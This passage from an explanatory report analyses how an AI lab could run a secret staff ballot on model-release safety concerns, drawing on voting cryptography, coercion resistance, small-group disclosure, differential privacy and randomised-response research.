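Each server disguises the ciphertexts as well as reordering them. It multiplies each one by a fresh encryption of 0, which it can do without reading the ballot. In the example, (2, 8) is an encryption of 0. Multiplying the first employee's (4, 13) by it gives (8, 12), which still encrypts a 1 but no longer looks like the ballot she sent. The server then passes the batch on with a proof that it didn't add or remove any ballots. After the last server has finished, the trustees decrypt the answers one by one. If even one server keeps its shuffle secret, nobody can trace an answer back to its sender.

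A weak shuffle left some ballots in the US state of Georgia traceable to the people who cast them. The state's scanners keep an electronic record of each ballot and put the records in random order before officials release them. A single machine does the shuffling, unlike in a mixnet. In 2022, researchers disclosed that anyone could undo the shuffle. In CITP's *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot* (2026), Max Springer, who is not a security researcher, reports doing so within a few hours using AI tools and public records. He recovered the order of 1.5 million ballots from the May 2026 primary, 98.9% of those cast in person. He could then combine that order with public logs of when people voted to work out how every voter at the vote centres in some counties had voted.

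The flaw doesn't let anyone change a vote, and a software update fixes it. Brumback (2026), in *The secret ballot has been an article of faith in US elections*, reports that many other places had installed the update but Georgia had not. J. Alex Halderman, one of the researchers who found the flaw, told her the episode shows how much easier such attacks become when AI can do the technical work.

An employer's network logs already record when people answered, which is the other half of the information Springer needed. This is a strong reason to add up the answers to the lab's yes-or-no question rather than shuffle them, because adding leaves no list of individual answers for anyone to put back in order.

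### Helios, a working system

Helios is an open-source voting website that combines most of these pieces. *Is your vote truly secret?* (2023) reports that more than 2 million votes have been cast with it. Helios's users include universities, the Association for Computing Machinery and the IACR.

In Helios, a voter makes her choice on a web page and her browser encrypts it. The browser could have changed her "no" to a "yes", so Helios lets her test it before she casts the ballot. She can ask the browser to reveal the random number it used, which lets her check what the ciphertext contains. That ballot is then void and she makes a new one. A rigged browser can't predict which ballots she will test. Once satisfied, she logs in and casts her ballot. Helios emails her a confirmation, and she can look for her ciphertext on a public list. When voting closes, the trustees decrypt the total and publish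 a proof that they did so correctly.

Researchers have found several problems with Helios. Keeler and Smyth report that neither of the released versions they examined, 2.0 and 3.1.4, meets their definition of ballot secrecy. In a ballot with three or more options, an attacker can copy someone's vote and rearrange its parts so that it no longer looks like a copy. This attack doesn't work on a yes-or-no ballot. Researchers proposed a repaired design in 2016 and proved that it provides secrecy and verifiability, but the main Helios project has seen very little development since about then. Helios also can't show that every ballot came from an eligible voter, so a dishonest server could add some. Belenios, a system built on the Helios code, fixes this by having voters sign their ballots. It has run hundreds of elections and went through a certification campaign in France in 2024.

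A dishonest server can also attack secrecy by throwing ballots away. If it discards or replaces every ballot except Ana's, the published total is her answer. *Ordinos* (Küsters, Liedtke and colleagues) notes that this threatens virtually all online voting systems, and that the defence is for voters to check that their ballots are on the list. Suppose each employee has a one-in-ten chance of checking. A server that drops 100 ballots then escapes notice about once in 38,000 attempts. The attack is much easier on a small ballot than on one for the whole company. In a separate ballot for the five evaluators, the server only has to get rid of four ballots, and there is a 66% chance that none of those four voters will check.

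### Pressure on the person answering

The measures described so far protect an answer after the employee's device has encrypted it. A manager may find it easier to target the employee herself.

A manager can stand behind an employee while she answers. If her work laptop runs software that records the screen or keyboard, he can also see her choice, because the software captures it before encryption begins. Küsters and colleagues' proof of privacy assumes that nobody has tampered with the voter's device, but the employer may have tampered with a company laptop. Following AIWI's advice to use a personal device and a private network protects her more here than any improvement to the mathematics would.

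A manager can ask for proof of an employee's answer, because the random number that hides the answer also works as a receipt. If the first employee tells her manager that r was 2, he can calculate 2² = 4 and 2 × 8² = 128, which leaves 13. The result matches her ciphertext, (4, 13), so he knows that she reported a concern. Neither Helios nor Belenios prevents this check.

Finally, the manager can enforce an order not to take part, because both systems show who voted and he can see which evaluator disobeyed him. The participation list also helps outsiders, who can ask why if all five evaluators are missing from it.

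### Voting again

One response is to let people change their answers. An employee who has to vote "yes" with her manager watching can vote "no" at home that evening, and only her last ballot counts. Helios works this way, though Bernhard and colleagues call it a weak defence against coercion. Estonia uses a stronger form of re-voting in its online elections.

Re-voting is easy to understand and needs no special equipment, but it fails if the coercer can watch the voter or keep the voter's device until voting closes. If the lab's ballot closes at 5 pm on a Friday, a manager can call a team meeting at 4:30 and have everyone vote in front of him. A deadline of midnight on Sunday would make this more awkward.

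The system also has to hide the second vote, because a public list showing two ballots from one employee would reveal that she voted again. Some systems therefore add dummy ballots to everyone's record. Loki, a design from 2024, uses dummies and also tries to protect people who come under pressure at the last minute. Each ballot carries an encrypted list of the voter's earlier ballots that she cast freely. The server counts the new ballot if the list is right and silently ignores it if the list is wrong, so a voter under pressure gives the coercer a false list.

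*On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias, 2026) identifies two ways to defeat Loki. People's voting habits are predictable, especially early in an election, so a coercer can guess the correct list and cast a ballot that the server will count. He can also detect whether someone obeyed an order not to vote. The first problem goes beyond Loki. The paper proves that no system in a large class, which includes all the well-known ones, can stop last-minute coercion unless the voter and the authorities share a secret beforehand.

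### Fake credentials

*Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, 2013) describes a system built around a secret. An employee pressured to reveal the secret can hand over a convincing fake.

1. When she registers, she receives a credential, which is a secret number. The registrar publishes the list of staff with an encrypted credential beside each name.
2. To answer, she posts her encrypted answer together with an encrypted copy of her credential. She does not give her name.
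3. If her manager demands the credential, she makes one up. He can cast ballots with it, and the system accepts them just as it accepts real ones.
4. After the ballot closes, the trustees shuffle everything and compare the encrypted credentials with the encrypted list, without decrypting either. They discard ballots whose credentials match nobody, and count the rest.

The manager can't tell whether the credential an employee gave him works. He also can't enforce an order to abstain, because no names appear on the ballots. All this depends on staff having an anonymous connection, since a network log would show who took part.

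The number of comparisons in this scheme grows with the square of the number of voters, so Juels and colleagues considered it practical only for small elections. The lab would need a few million comparisons, so computing power is unlikely to be the obstacle, and later designs need far fewer. Registration is harder, because each employee has to receive her credential somewhere her employer can't observe. She also has to lie to her manager in person, which some people will find harder than saying nothing.

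Merino, Azhir and colleagues (2024), in *E-Vote Your Conscience*, recruited 150 people in a park in suburban Boston for a mock election and gave 120 of them the option of creating fake credentials. Of the 120, 96% understood what the fakes were for, and 53% said they would create some in a real election. But 10% voted with a fake by mistake. The system can't warn voters that they are using a fake, because the warning would also alert a coercer. If evaluators made that mistake at the same rate, there would be a 41% chance of losing at least one of the five answers. Participants also voted shortly after registering, so the study didn't test whether people would remember which credential was real a year later.

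A dishonest registrar could give voters only fake credentials. The system in the study guards against this with a kiosk that prints credentials on receipt paper. For a real credential, the kiosk prints a code before the voter chooses an envelope and scans it. For a fake one, she scans an envelope first and the kiosk then prints everything at once. The envelope supplies the challenge, like the 9 in the earlier example, so a kiosk that scans it before printing the code can fake the proof. Both receipts look valid afterwards, and only the voter knows the order of the steps, which she can't prove to anyone.

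This system is complicated for a lab to run, and no study has tested it on staff answering to their own managers. It makes most sense where managers watch staff vote or demand their passwords. If managers only read logs, letting staff vote on personal phones over a long period would solve much of the problem far more simply.

### Revealing only whether the count passed a threshold

All of the systems above reveal the exact tally, which the lab may not need. If the lab has promised to delay the release when 20 or more people report a concern, it only has to know whether the tally reached 20.

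Ordinos can answer that question without revealing the total. Employees encrypt their answers, and the system adds them up much as Helios does. Without decrypting the total, the trustees jointly compare it with an encrypted 20. This produces an encrypted 1 if the total is at least 20, or an encrypted 0 if it isn't. The trustees decrypt only that result, so even they don't learn whether the total was 37 or 370. They also publish a proof that they ran the comparison correctly.

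The comparison uses Paillier encryption instead of the ElGamal variant because Paillier lets the trustees decrypt a number directly, without trying possible values. In Küsters and colleagues' tests, one comparison took about 10 seconds on an ordinary desktop or laptop, regardless of how many people had voted. Their prototype created the trustees' key shares centrally, which a real system would need to avoid.

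Publishing "fewer than 20" instead of an exact count better protects a lone dissenter. A published tally of 1 may make a manager wonder who it was, whereas "fewer than 20" doesn't reveal whether anyone reported a concern. But the lab loses information it may badly need. If all five evaluators say "no" and nobody else does, the result is still "fewer than 20", and the release goes ahead as if nobody had objected.

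An employer can also exploit a threshold. Küsters and colleagues describe a "balancing attack", in which dishonest voters bring the count close to the point where one honest vote decides the result. In the lab, a manager with 19 accomplices could have them all report concerns. If even one other person did so, the result would reach 20 and he would know that there was a real dissenter to look for, although he would also have triggered the delay himself.

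The lab has to set the threshold before the ballot and compare the tally with it only once. If the trustees agreed to compare the tally with 1,000, then with 500 or 1,500, and so on, they could find the exact tally in eleven steps.

Some organisations might want someone to know the count. *Kryvos* describes a system in which the authorities learn the full tally but publish only the outcome, with a proof that it is correct. In the lab, an outside trustee who saw a tally of 19 could press the board to ask more questions before the release. The trustee would also be one more person management could pressure for the number.

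## What a published count reveals about individuals

Even if encryption hides every ballot, the published total can still reveal how individuals voted. For example, a separate tally of 5 out of 5 for the evaluation team would show how every member voted. The lab can prevent this only by choosing carefully which totals to publish and how exact to make them.

### Small groups and narrow questions

A unanimous tally reveals everyone's answer. A tally of 0 out of 5 puts nobody at risk, since "no concern" is the answer management wanted, but 5 out of 5 is dangerous because it shows that every evaluator objected. If each evaluator independently has a 70% chance of reporting a concern, the chance that all five do so is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. For a team of 12, it is 0.7¹², or about 1.4%.

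Those figures are probably too optimistic, because people on the same team read the same test results. Suppose each evaluator has a 95% chance of objecting in the half of releases where the evidence is plainly weak, and a 45% chance in the other half. Each person still objects 70% of the time, but all five object in about 40% of releases, and all members of a team of 12 object in about 27%. A larger team gives much less protection when its members have a good reason to agree.

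A tally can do harm even if it isn't unanimous. If the team's tally is 4 out of 5, a manager with no other information can be 80% sure that any given member reported a concern. If the count is 37 in a company of 2,000, that probability averages only 1.85% per employee.

Team members can infer more from the count than their manager can, because they can subtract their own answers. If four of the five members answered "no" and the team lead answered "yes", the lead knows that everyone else answered "no". If three answered "no", the two who answered "yes" can identify them by telling each other how they answered, but only if they believe each other. Receipts would let the two prove their answers, so receipt-freeness protects the other members as well as the person who would hold the receipt.

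A narrow question can undo the protection of a large group. Suppose the lab asks all 2,000 staff, "Do you know of a test result that is missing from the safety report?" and only two people handled the results. If the count is one "yes", each of the two is 50% likely to have given it, and the one who didn't knows that the other did. A count of two identifies both. The other 1,998 employees don't help hide them, since none of them could have known. "Is the safety evidence good enough to release this model?" is a much safer question because anyone might answer "no".

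### How many voters election results expose

Elections provide some data on this, because many American counties publish results for small groups of voters and also keep public lists of who voted. Kuriwaki, Lewis and Morse (2023), in *Privacy Violations in Election Results*, studied the 2020 general election in Maricopa County, Arizona, where 2,089,563 people voted. They used the county's electronic record of each ballot. The records omit names but include each voter's precinct (local voting district), ballot style (the contests she could vote in) and voting method (by mail or in person).

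The researchers sorted the ballots into groups that shared these details. They looked for groups in which everyone had made the same choice in at least one of about 60 contests, since anyone with the list of voters could match those choices to names. They also counted voters in groups where all but one person had made the same choice, because the lone dissenter could subtract her own vote, as the team lead did above, and learn how the others had voted.

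| What the county publishes | Voters exposed to everyone | Share of all voters | Further voters exposed to one dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals by precinct | 19 | 0.0009% | 56 |
| Totals by precinct and voting method | 1,088 | 0.05% | 1,225 |
| Every individual ballot | 3,492 | 0.17% | 2,798 |

The county's normal practice was to publish totals by precinct and voting method. (Arizona's appeals court has since upheld the county's refusal to release individual ballot records from 2024, according to *Arizona Court of Appeals Affirms Denial of Public Records Request*.)

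The average Maricopa precinct had about 2,800 voters, so the whole example lab is smaller than one precinct. The precinct figures are therefore encouraging for a single company-wide tally. The risk comes from dividing the total further, and it falls mostly on people in rare categories. Provisional ballots, which go to voters whose names may be missing from the precinct's list, and ballots limited to federal offices made up 0.6% of the total but accounted for 86% of the voters whom individual ballot records would expose. A provisional voter had a 27% chance of exposure, compared with 0.06% for someone voting by mail. A lab could easily create a rare category by publishing a separate line for, say, six people who voted on paper because they were on leave.

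Low turnout also makes exposure more likely. The county's 2022 primary had about a third as many voters in the same number of precincts, and Kuriwaki and colleagues found that a voter was two to five times as likely to be exposed. A staff ballot that most people ignore would have the same problem. If the lab can see who took part, anonymity depends on how many people answered, not how many were invited.

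These results apply only imperfectly to an office. The study counts a voter as exposed if any one of some 60 contests reveals her choice, whereas the lab asks only one question, so in that respect the study overstates the risk to staff. But Kuriwaki and colleagues give little weight to probable guesses, partly because American campaigns already know a great deal about voters' politics. Even their looser measure requires 95% confidence. An evaluator whom managers suspected with 80% confidence would not count as exposed, though she could still lose her next promotion because of that suspicion.

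The lab could make a unanimous result less likely by offering "I don't know enough to say" as an answer and leaving it out of the tally. In the Maricopa findings, almost every voter chose a presidential candidate, but close to 40% skipped the question of whether to keep a particular judge, and those abstentions nearly always prevented a unanimous result. If 40% of evaluators chose the new answer and the rest objected at the old rate of 70%, each would have a 42% chance of reporting a concern, and the chance of all five doing so would fall from 17% to 1.3%. Evaluators are the people least likely to need that option, however, so fewer than 40% might choose it.

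### Comparing two counts

Comparing two counts that look harmless separately can reveal a person's answer. This is called differencing, and it works whenever the two counts cover the same people except for one.

Suppose the lab announces 37 concerns among 2,000 staff. It then learns that one voter was an ineligible contractor, removes her ballot, and publishes a corrected result of 36 out of 1,999. Although the correction is accurate, it reveals to the whole company that she reported a concern.

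Breaking a count down by group causes the same problem. If the lab reports 12 concerns among the 40 people in its safety department, and a second chart shows 11 concerns among the 39 who have been there for more than a year, readers can subtract to learn that the department's only newcomer reported a concern. A rule against publishing counts for small groups would not have prevented this, because both groups are large.

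LinkedIn faced this problem when it built a system for answering analysts' questions about activity on its site. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (2020) gives differencing as one of the main reasons the company looked for a stronger form of protection. The danger grows with the number of questions people can ask. Many staff surveys let managers filter the results on an online dashboard. With ten two-way filters, such as "manager or not" and "London or not", a manager can define 3¹⁰ = 59,049 groups, because each filter can take either value or stay off. Some pairs of those groups will almost certainly differ by one person.

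Comparisons between dates are usually weaker evidence. If the tally falls from 37 in March to 36 in April and one evaluator left in between, she may have been one of the 37, or somebody else may have changed their mind. A change of one doesn't identify anyone in a company where 30 people join or leave each month, but in a team of 12 where nothing else has changed, it strongly suggests that the person who left had been counted.

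### Withholding results for small groups

The usual defence is small-group suppression, which means publishing nothing about any group below a minimum size. Kuriwaki and colleagues describe several ways election officials do this. Nevada, New Mexico and Florida have laws against breaking down a precinct's results by voting method when a group is too small, with thresholds of five, ten or thirty votes. Many Colorado counties blank out the choices on ballots from groups of fewer than ten. Germany merges any precinct with fewer than 50 votes into another one.

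A higher redaction threshold protects more of the people at risk but also hides more harmless information. If Maricopa had released individual ballots but redacted those from groups of five or fewer, it would have prevented 65% of the exposures. Preventing them all would have required a threshold of 31, which would also have redacted the ballots of more than 11,000 voters who were never at risk.

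Official staff surveys are a closer comparison for the lab. The largest in the US was the Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey, which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) ran from 2002. In 2024, 674,207 employees completed it. It asked employees whether they could report a suspected violation of the law without fear of reprisal, so an honest answer could be awkward. According to OPM's *Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey Results Technical Report* (2024), members of small subgroups in particular contacted the help desk about confidentiality.

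The thresholds have varied. NIH's *How the Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey (FEVS) Stays Confidential* (2019) told staff at the National Institutes of Health that their employer received results by work unit, in units of ten, and never saw individual answers. In its 2024 reports on demographic groups, OPM withheld results for any group with fewer than four responses. In its public data file, at least five people had to share every combination of workplace and personal details.

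The *Employee Survey Playbook* (OPM, 2026) tells federal agencies to withhold results for any group with fewer than 10 respondents, and to set a higher minimum where a combination of personal details could identify someone. Agencies must now run their own surveys. *Annual Employee Survey Administration Requirements* (Kupor, 2026) told them in July 2026 that OPM would stop running the Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey (FEVS), and OPM made the change formal that November (Wagner, 2026, *OPM formally ends FEVS in favor of agency-specific surveys*).

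NJTODAY.NEWS's *Federal employee viewpoint survey ends* (2026) reports a concern that surveys run by agencies may be less confidential. That seems right to me given the design, since the employer now holds the answers. Suppression limits only what the employer publishes. Agencies must also send OPM and the White House budget office a file with one row per respondent, including a work-unit code. Staff therefore must trust everyone who can open that file, as well as the rules for the public report.

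A minimum group size also doesn't protect people's answers when everyone in the group gives the same one. In OPM's public file, at least five people matched any one person's description. If all of them gave the same answer, a reader looking for one person would learn her answer without knowing which of them she was. The same is true of a 12-person team that passes the new threshold of 10 and reports 12 concerns.

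The lab has to decide which teams' results to withhold before anyone votes, based on the size of each team. If it withheld only unanimous results, a missing result would reveal that the team was unanimous, and most readers would guess which way a team of evaluators had voted.

### Recovering a withheld figure

Suppression often fails because readers can work out the missing number. Suppose the lab sets a minimum size of 10 and publishes this:

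| Department | Staff | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 700 | 14 |
| Engineering | 800 | 11 |
| Legal | 20 | 2 |
| Evaluation team | 5 | withheld |
| Everyone else | 475 | 5 |
| Whole company | 2,000 | 37 |

The published departments add up to 32 concerns and the company total is 37, so a reader can work out that all five evaluators said "no", even though the table leaves their count blank.

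*Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (2019) describes the general method, in which an attacker requests the count for a large group, requests it again for the same group without the person of interest, and subtracts the second count from the first. Both counts are too large to be suppressed. American election results allow a similar subtraction, because the states that withhold small precinct figures still publish complete totals for counties and for the whole state.

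Best Places to Work's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a similar arrangement in the Public Service Viewpoint Survey, an unofficial survey that 11,083 federal employees answered. The survey gives no separate result for agencies with fewer than 30 responses, but it includes their answers in the government-wide scores. With several agencies hidden, a reader could work out at most a combined figure for all of them. If a survey like this published exact counts and hid only one agency, a reader could work out that agency's result.

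The remedy is to withhold at least one more figure. OPM had a rule for this in 2024, and its technical report gives the example of 100 respondents who include two senior leaders, with every other rank well represented. If OPM had hidden only the senior leaders' figure, readers could have worked it out from the rest, so it withheld the results for the entire question. In another example, three managers and two senior leaders were both too small a group to report, so OPM hid both figures and published the others. Readers could work out that the two ranks together made up 5% of respondents, but not how that 5% was split.

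If the lab also withheld the legal department's figure, readers would learn only that 25 lawyers and evaluators had raised seven concerns between them. This reveals less, but a manager who thinks the lawyers are unlikely to object could still guess that most of the concerns came from evaluators. Permanently merging the evaluators into a large department, or publishing only the company total, would be safer.

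### Adding noise to the total

The lab can also add a small random amount to the tally before publishing it, so that nobody can subtract one count from another and be sure what the difference means. A survey can instead randomise each answer before counting it. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's answer can change the published result. NIST, the US standards agency, says that large technology companies and the Census Bureau have used it successfully.

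The protection is stronger when a number called ε (epsilon) is smaller. Under differential privacy, if one evaluator changes her answer from "no" to "yes" and everyone else's answers stay the same, the probability of any result the lab might publish can rise or fall by at most a factor of e^ε, where e is about 2.718.

For a count, the lab can achieve this with Laplace noise of scale 1/ε:

1. The trustees compute the true tally, for example 37.
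2. They draw a random number x from a distribution whose density is proportional to e^(−ε|x|). Small values are the most likely, and positive and negative values are equally likely.
3. They add x to the tally, round to the nearest whole number, and publish the result.

This works because one person can change the true tally by at most 1. The noise needed to produce any given published figure then also changes by at most 1, which changes the figure's probability by a factor of at most e^ε.

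With ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7. If a manager thought there was an even chance that an evaluator had said "no", the published figure could raise his confidence to 73% at most. If he already knew how the other 1,999 people answered, an exact count would let him work out the evaluator's answer, but the 73% limit would still hold for the published figure. This is why the method can withstand subtraction and differencing.

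The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 1.4 when ε = 1. This hardly matters in a company of 2,000, where a true tally of 37 has a 99% chance of being published as a number between 33 and 41, and no sensible decision depends on the difference. But the same noise makes the evaluation team's count too unreliable to use. That count can only run from 0 to 5, and the published figure would be wrong 61% of the time and off by two or more 22% of the time.

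Less noise would make the team's figure more accurate but weaken the protection. With ε = 3, the figure is wrong only 22% of the time, but the factor rises to about 20, and the manager's confidence could go from 50% to 95%. No setting makes a five-person tally both useful and private.

Differential privacy also protects individuals less than people may assume, because it limits only what the evaluator's own answer adds to a manager's knowledge. He can still draw conclusions about her from her colleagues' answers. If the published count shows that about 190 people in a department of 200 reported a concern, he can infer a roughly 95% chance that any given member did, even one who never voted. The noise added to the count barely changes that estimate. NIST mentions software vendors who may guarantee that nobody can be re-identified from a database, and it published Near, Darais and colleagues'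 *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025) to help organisations judge such claims.

### Repeated counts

Each new count reveals a little more about individuals, and the values of ε add up. Suppose the lab asks the same question every month and publishes a noisy tally with ε = 0.5. One tally can multiply a manager's odds that a particular person said "no" by at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. Twelve tallies have a combined ε of 6, so they can multiply those odds by up to e^6, or about 400, which could take the manager from 50% confidence to more than 99%.

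This worst case requires the evaluator to give the same answer every month and the manager to know everyone else's answers. But the lab can't promise its staff anything better without knowing what the manager knows. To keep the yearly total at ε = 1, the lab would have to run each monthly ballot at ε = 1/12, which means adding noise with a standard deviation of about 17. A true tally of 37 could easily appear as 20 or 54. Holding only four ballots a year would reduce the standard deviation to 5.7, which is tolerable for a company-wide figure.

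Breakdowns use up the allowance in the same way. If the lab publishes a noisy tally for each department, each employee affects only one tally, so the whole set uses ε once. Adding a breakdown by office uses another ε, because each employee then affects two published figures.

Publishing the same ballot count repeatedly with fresh noise is a mistake, because readers can average enough of the figures to find the true count. *Averaging Attacks* shows this for a system that adds −1, 0 or 1 at random to each answer. Drawing the noise once and reusing it whenever anyone asks for the same count prevents the attack.

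### What noise does to decisions

Election officials have mostly avoided adding noise to results, but North Carolina adds an undisclosed random number to some of its detailed results. The state warns that the candidate who leads in those figures may not be the certified winner. Kuriwaki and colleagues consider the method a poor fit for elections because differential privacy limits how much any single vote can affect the result, while a single vote has to decide a tied race. In *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting*, Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues (2026) work out how large a margin various voting rules need before a noisy count reliably picks the right winner, and prove that some margin is unavoidable.

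Noise in the published count creates a small problem for a lab that has promised to delay a release at 20 concerns. With ε = 1 and exactly 20 real concerns, the published figure falls below 20 about 30% of the time, and the release goes ahead. With 23 concerns, this happens 1.5% of the time. The lab could reasonably accept this error if it told staff beforehand that the threshold applies to the noisy figure.

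Noise also makes the count harder to check. If management draws the random number, it can deliberately lower the count by five and attribute the difference to chance. North Carolina has not published its method for adding noise, so outsiders can't properly account for it. The lab would need to publish ε and have somebody other than management generate the noise.

I doubt that adding noise to a single company-wide tally is worth this trouble. *How Private Are Commonly-Used Voting Rules?* (2018) analyses the privacy of exact election results when an observer is uncertain how other people voted. A manager who doesn't know how most of the other 1,999 employees answered learns almost nothing about one employee from whether the count is 36 or 37.

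### Which counts the example lab could publish

| Count | Safe to publish? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tally for all 2,000 staff, published once, on a general question | Yes, unless nearly everyone objects | At 37 concerns, average suspicion is 1.85% |
| The same tally, corrected after removing one voter | No | The change reveals her answer |
| Company-wide tally on something only two people could know | No | The real group is two people |
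| Exact tally for the evaluation team | No | A result of 4 or 5 exposes the team |
| Company total and every department except the evaluation team | No | Readers can subtract |
| Noisy tally for the evaluation team, ε = 1 | Fairly, but useless | It is wrong 61% of the time |
| Noisy company-wide tally, ε = 1, once a year | Yes | It is accurate to within about four |
| Noisy company-wide tally, ε = 0.5, every month | Not for a whole year | The total reaches ε = 6 |

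Before the ballot opens, the lab should list the totals it will publish, and it should stick to that list even if a journalist or board member asks for another breakdown. Encrypted counting makes this easier because the trustees can decrypt the company total without producing an evaluation-team subtotal that someone could leak.

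## Adding random reports to protect the real ones

Encryption protects an evaluator's answer only while nobody decrypts it. If the trustees misuse their keys, or the lab hires a survey firm instead, a leaked file could show a manager who reported a concern. The lab can guard against this by mixing false concerns with the real ones, so that a concern beside somebody's name no longer proves that she reported it. Adding noise only to the final tally wouldn't protect her, because the individual answers would still be accurate.

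### Letting the respondent add the noise

In a randomised response survey, chance can alter some answers before the interviewer hears them. Warner, in *Randomized Response* (1965), proposed giving each person a spinner. In a lab's version, the spinner might point to "I have a concern" 75% of the time and to "I have no concern" the rest of the time. The employee spins it where the interviewer can't see, then says "yes" if it points to the statement that is true of her and "no" if it doesn't. The interviewer doesn't know which statement she is answering.

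Suppose 20 people in a group of 200 have a concern. Each of them says "yes" 75% of the time, and each of the other 180 says "yes" 25% of the time, so the interviewer should hear about 15 + 45 = 60. Only a quarter of those come from people with a concern. If π is the true share of people with a concern and p is the chance that the spinner points to the first statement, then:

share saying "yes" = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p)

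Solving for π gives the estimate:

π = (share saying "yes" − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

Here that is (0.30 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.10, or 10%, which is correct.

Using a spinner makes a survey less precise. Warner calculated that if half the population has the sensitive trait, a survey with a 75% spinner needs about 400 people to be as precise as a direct survey of 100 honest ones. So the spinner is worth using only if enough people would otherwise lie. In one of his comparisons, 60% of the population has the trait, the spinner is set at 70%, and the survey covers 1,000 people. If 5% of those with the trait would deny it when asked directly, the spinner makes the average squared error 36% larger. If 30% would deny it, the spinner cuts that error to about a twentieth. Both figures assume that everyone tells the truth when using the spinner.

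In a simpler version that uses a die, an employee rolls it in private, says "yes" if it lands on 1 or 2, and otherwise tells the truth. Someone with a concern always says "yes", so only the answers of people without one are random. *An Improved Randomized Response Strategy* (Mangat, 1994) proposed a design that also randomizes only the answers of people without the sensitive trait, and assumed that these people have no reason to lie.

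Lab staff have a reason to ignore the die. An engineer who thinks the safety evidence is fine but rolls a 1 has to tell her employer that she has a concern. Nobody else can see her roll, so she can say "no" anyway.

When people without a concern refuse to say "yes" as the die instructs, they weaken the protection for everyone else. Suppose 20 of 200 people have a concern. If everyone follows the rules, those 20 say "yes", and so do about 60 of the other 180 because of the die, so about a quarter of the "yes" answers are real. If half of the 60 refuse, there are 50 "yes" answers and 40% are real. This makes saying "yes" more incriminating, which gives more people a reason to refuse. If all 60 refuse, only the 20 people with a concern say "yes", and they have no cover.

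The estimate also fails. Fifty out of 200 is 25%, but the die alone should make a third of people say "yes", so the formula for the dice version gives minus 12.5% as the share of people with a concern.

The evidence on randomised response is mixed. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) cites 2016 research by Rosenfeld and others in which the method did better than direct questions in large, one-off surveys. But it also cites Chuang and others (2020), who found that so many respondents ignored the instructions and gave the least sensitive answer that the usual formulas couldn't recover the true rate.

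*Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024) studied the same problem in laboratory experiments. The paper's theory predicts that randomised response will do no better than a direct question when people fear retaliation, because they can disobey the die. It did do better in the laboratory, but participants moved towards the predicted behaviour when they could learn from other people's experience. Colleagues at an AI lab talk to each other and would face the same ballot before every release, so they would probably learn too. In their 2019 working paper, Chassang and Zehnder concluded that organisations cannot use randomised response systematically.

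### Hard garbling

The obvious fix is to have the system randomize the answers instead of asking the employee to roll a die. Under hard garbling, she gives her answer, and the system keeps every real concern and changes a set share, q, of the "no concern" answers to concerns. Because the system makes the changes, no employee can opt out of them.

If π is again the true share of people with a concern, the share that the system records as having one, λ, is:

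λ = π + (1 − π)q

Subtracting q from both sides gives λ − q = π(1 − q), so the lab can recover the true share:

π = (λ − q) / (1 − q)

For the same 200 people, with q at 20%, the average result looks like this:

| | People | Recorded as a concern | Recorded as no concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a concern | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Has no concern | 180 | 36 | 144 |
| Total | 200 | 56 | 144 |

The recorded rate is 56 out of 200, or 28%, so the estimated rate of real concerns is (0.28 − 0.20) / 0.80 = 10%. Of the 56 recorded concerns, 20 are real, so a manager who stole the file could be only 36% sure that any one of those people had reported one.

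Hard garbling also makes the estimate less precise. If the 200 people are a random sample from a larger workforce, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points, for a direct survey and √(0.28 × 0.72 / 200) / 0.8, or 4.0 points, with garbling. If the 200 are the whole workforce and everyone answers, a direct count has no sampling error, but garbling still adds an error of about 3.4 points, or seven people. Garbling is worthwhile only if fear would otherwise keep more than about seven of the 20 from reporting.

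In the example lab, with 37 real concerns among 2,000 staff, the error is much more serious. If the system decides separately for each "no concern" answer whether to change it, it will create an average of about 393 false concerns, typically varying by about 18. After the correction, the lab's estimate of 37 would have a standard error of 22.

Boudreau and colleagues avoid most of this error with a method they call blocked garbling. The system randomly picks exactly 400 of the 2,000 staff in advance and records a concern for each of them, whatever they answer. A few of the 37 people with real concerns will be among the 400, but their records would have shown a concern anyway. The only uncertainty is how many of the 37 the system picked, so the standard error falls from 22 to 3.

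If the number of false concerns per team is fixed, a manager who knows it can work out the minimum number of real ones. For example, if he knows that the lottery picked exactly one member of the evaluation team to file a false concern, and a leaked file shows three concerns from that team, at least two are real. A single lottery across the whole company reveals much less about any one team.

### How noise weakens a threat

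A manager who is only 36% sure may still punish everyone on the list. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) analyses how far noise can help against someone who threatens retaliation in advance. The model has a principal who wants to stop misconduct, an agent who may be guilty of it, and a monitor who could report him. At the lab, these might be the board, a research director hiding bad test results, and an evaluator who has seen them.

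The director doesn't see what the evaluator tells the board, but he can see whether the board opens an inquiry. He warns her that if it ever does, he will end her career.

Suppose the board opens an inquiry whenever an employee reports her director, and never otherwise. An inquiry then proves that she reported him, so he can threaten to punish her if one opens. If the threat works, she stays silent, there is no inquiry, and he never has to carry it out. The board can therefore end up receiving no reports under this policy.

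Now suppose the board also opens an inquiry in 20% of the cases where she reports nothing. If the director carries out his threat, he will punish an obedient evaluator one time in five, and each time he loses somebody useful. Silence also protects her less, because reporting now raises her risk of punishment to 100% from 20% instead of from zero. The director could make his threat milder to limit his losses, but then she has less reason to obey it.

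The argument depends on the director being able to make a credible threat to punish the evaluator, perhaps because he has a reputation to keep up. Otherwise, a purely selfish director might not bother, since punishing the evaluator won't stop an inquiry that has already begun. The model fits a manager who retaliates deliberately better than one who retaliates in anger.

He also has to know that some inquiries are random. If he believes that every inquiry means somebody betrayed him, he will punish someone each time, and the random inquiries will only add innocent victims. Boudreau and colleagues make the same point about surveys. For hard garbling to work in the long run, managers as well as staff must understand that a recorded complaint may be one that nobody intended.

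They express an employee's choice as a formula. With slightly different letters from theirs, someone with a real concern reports it if:

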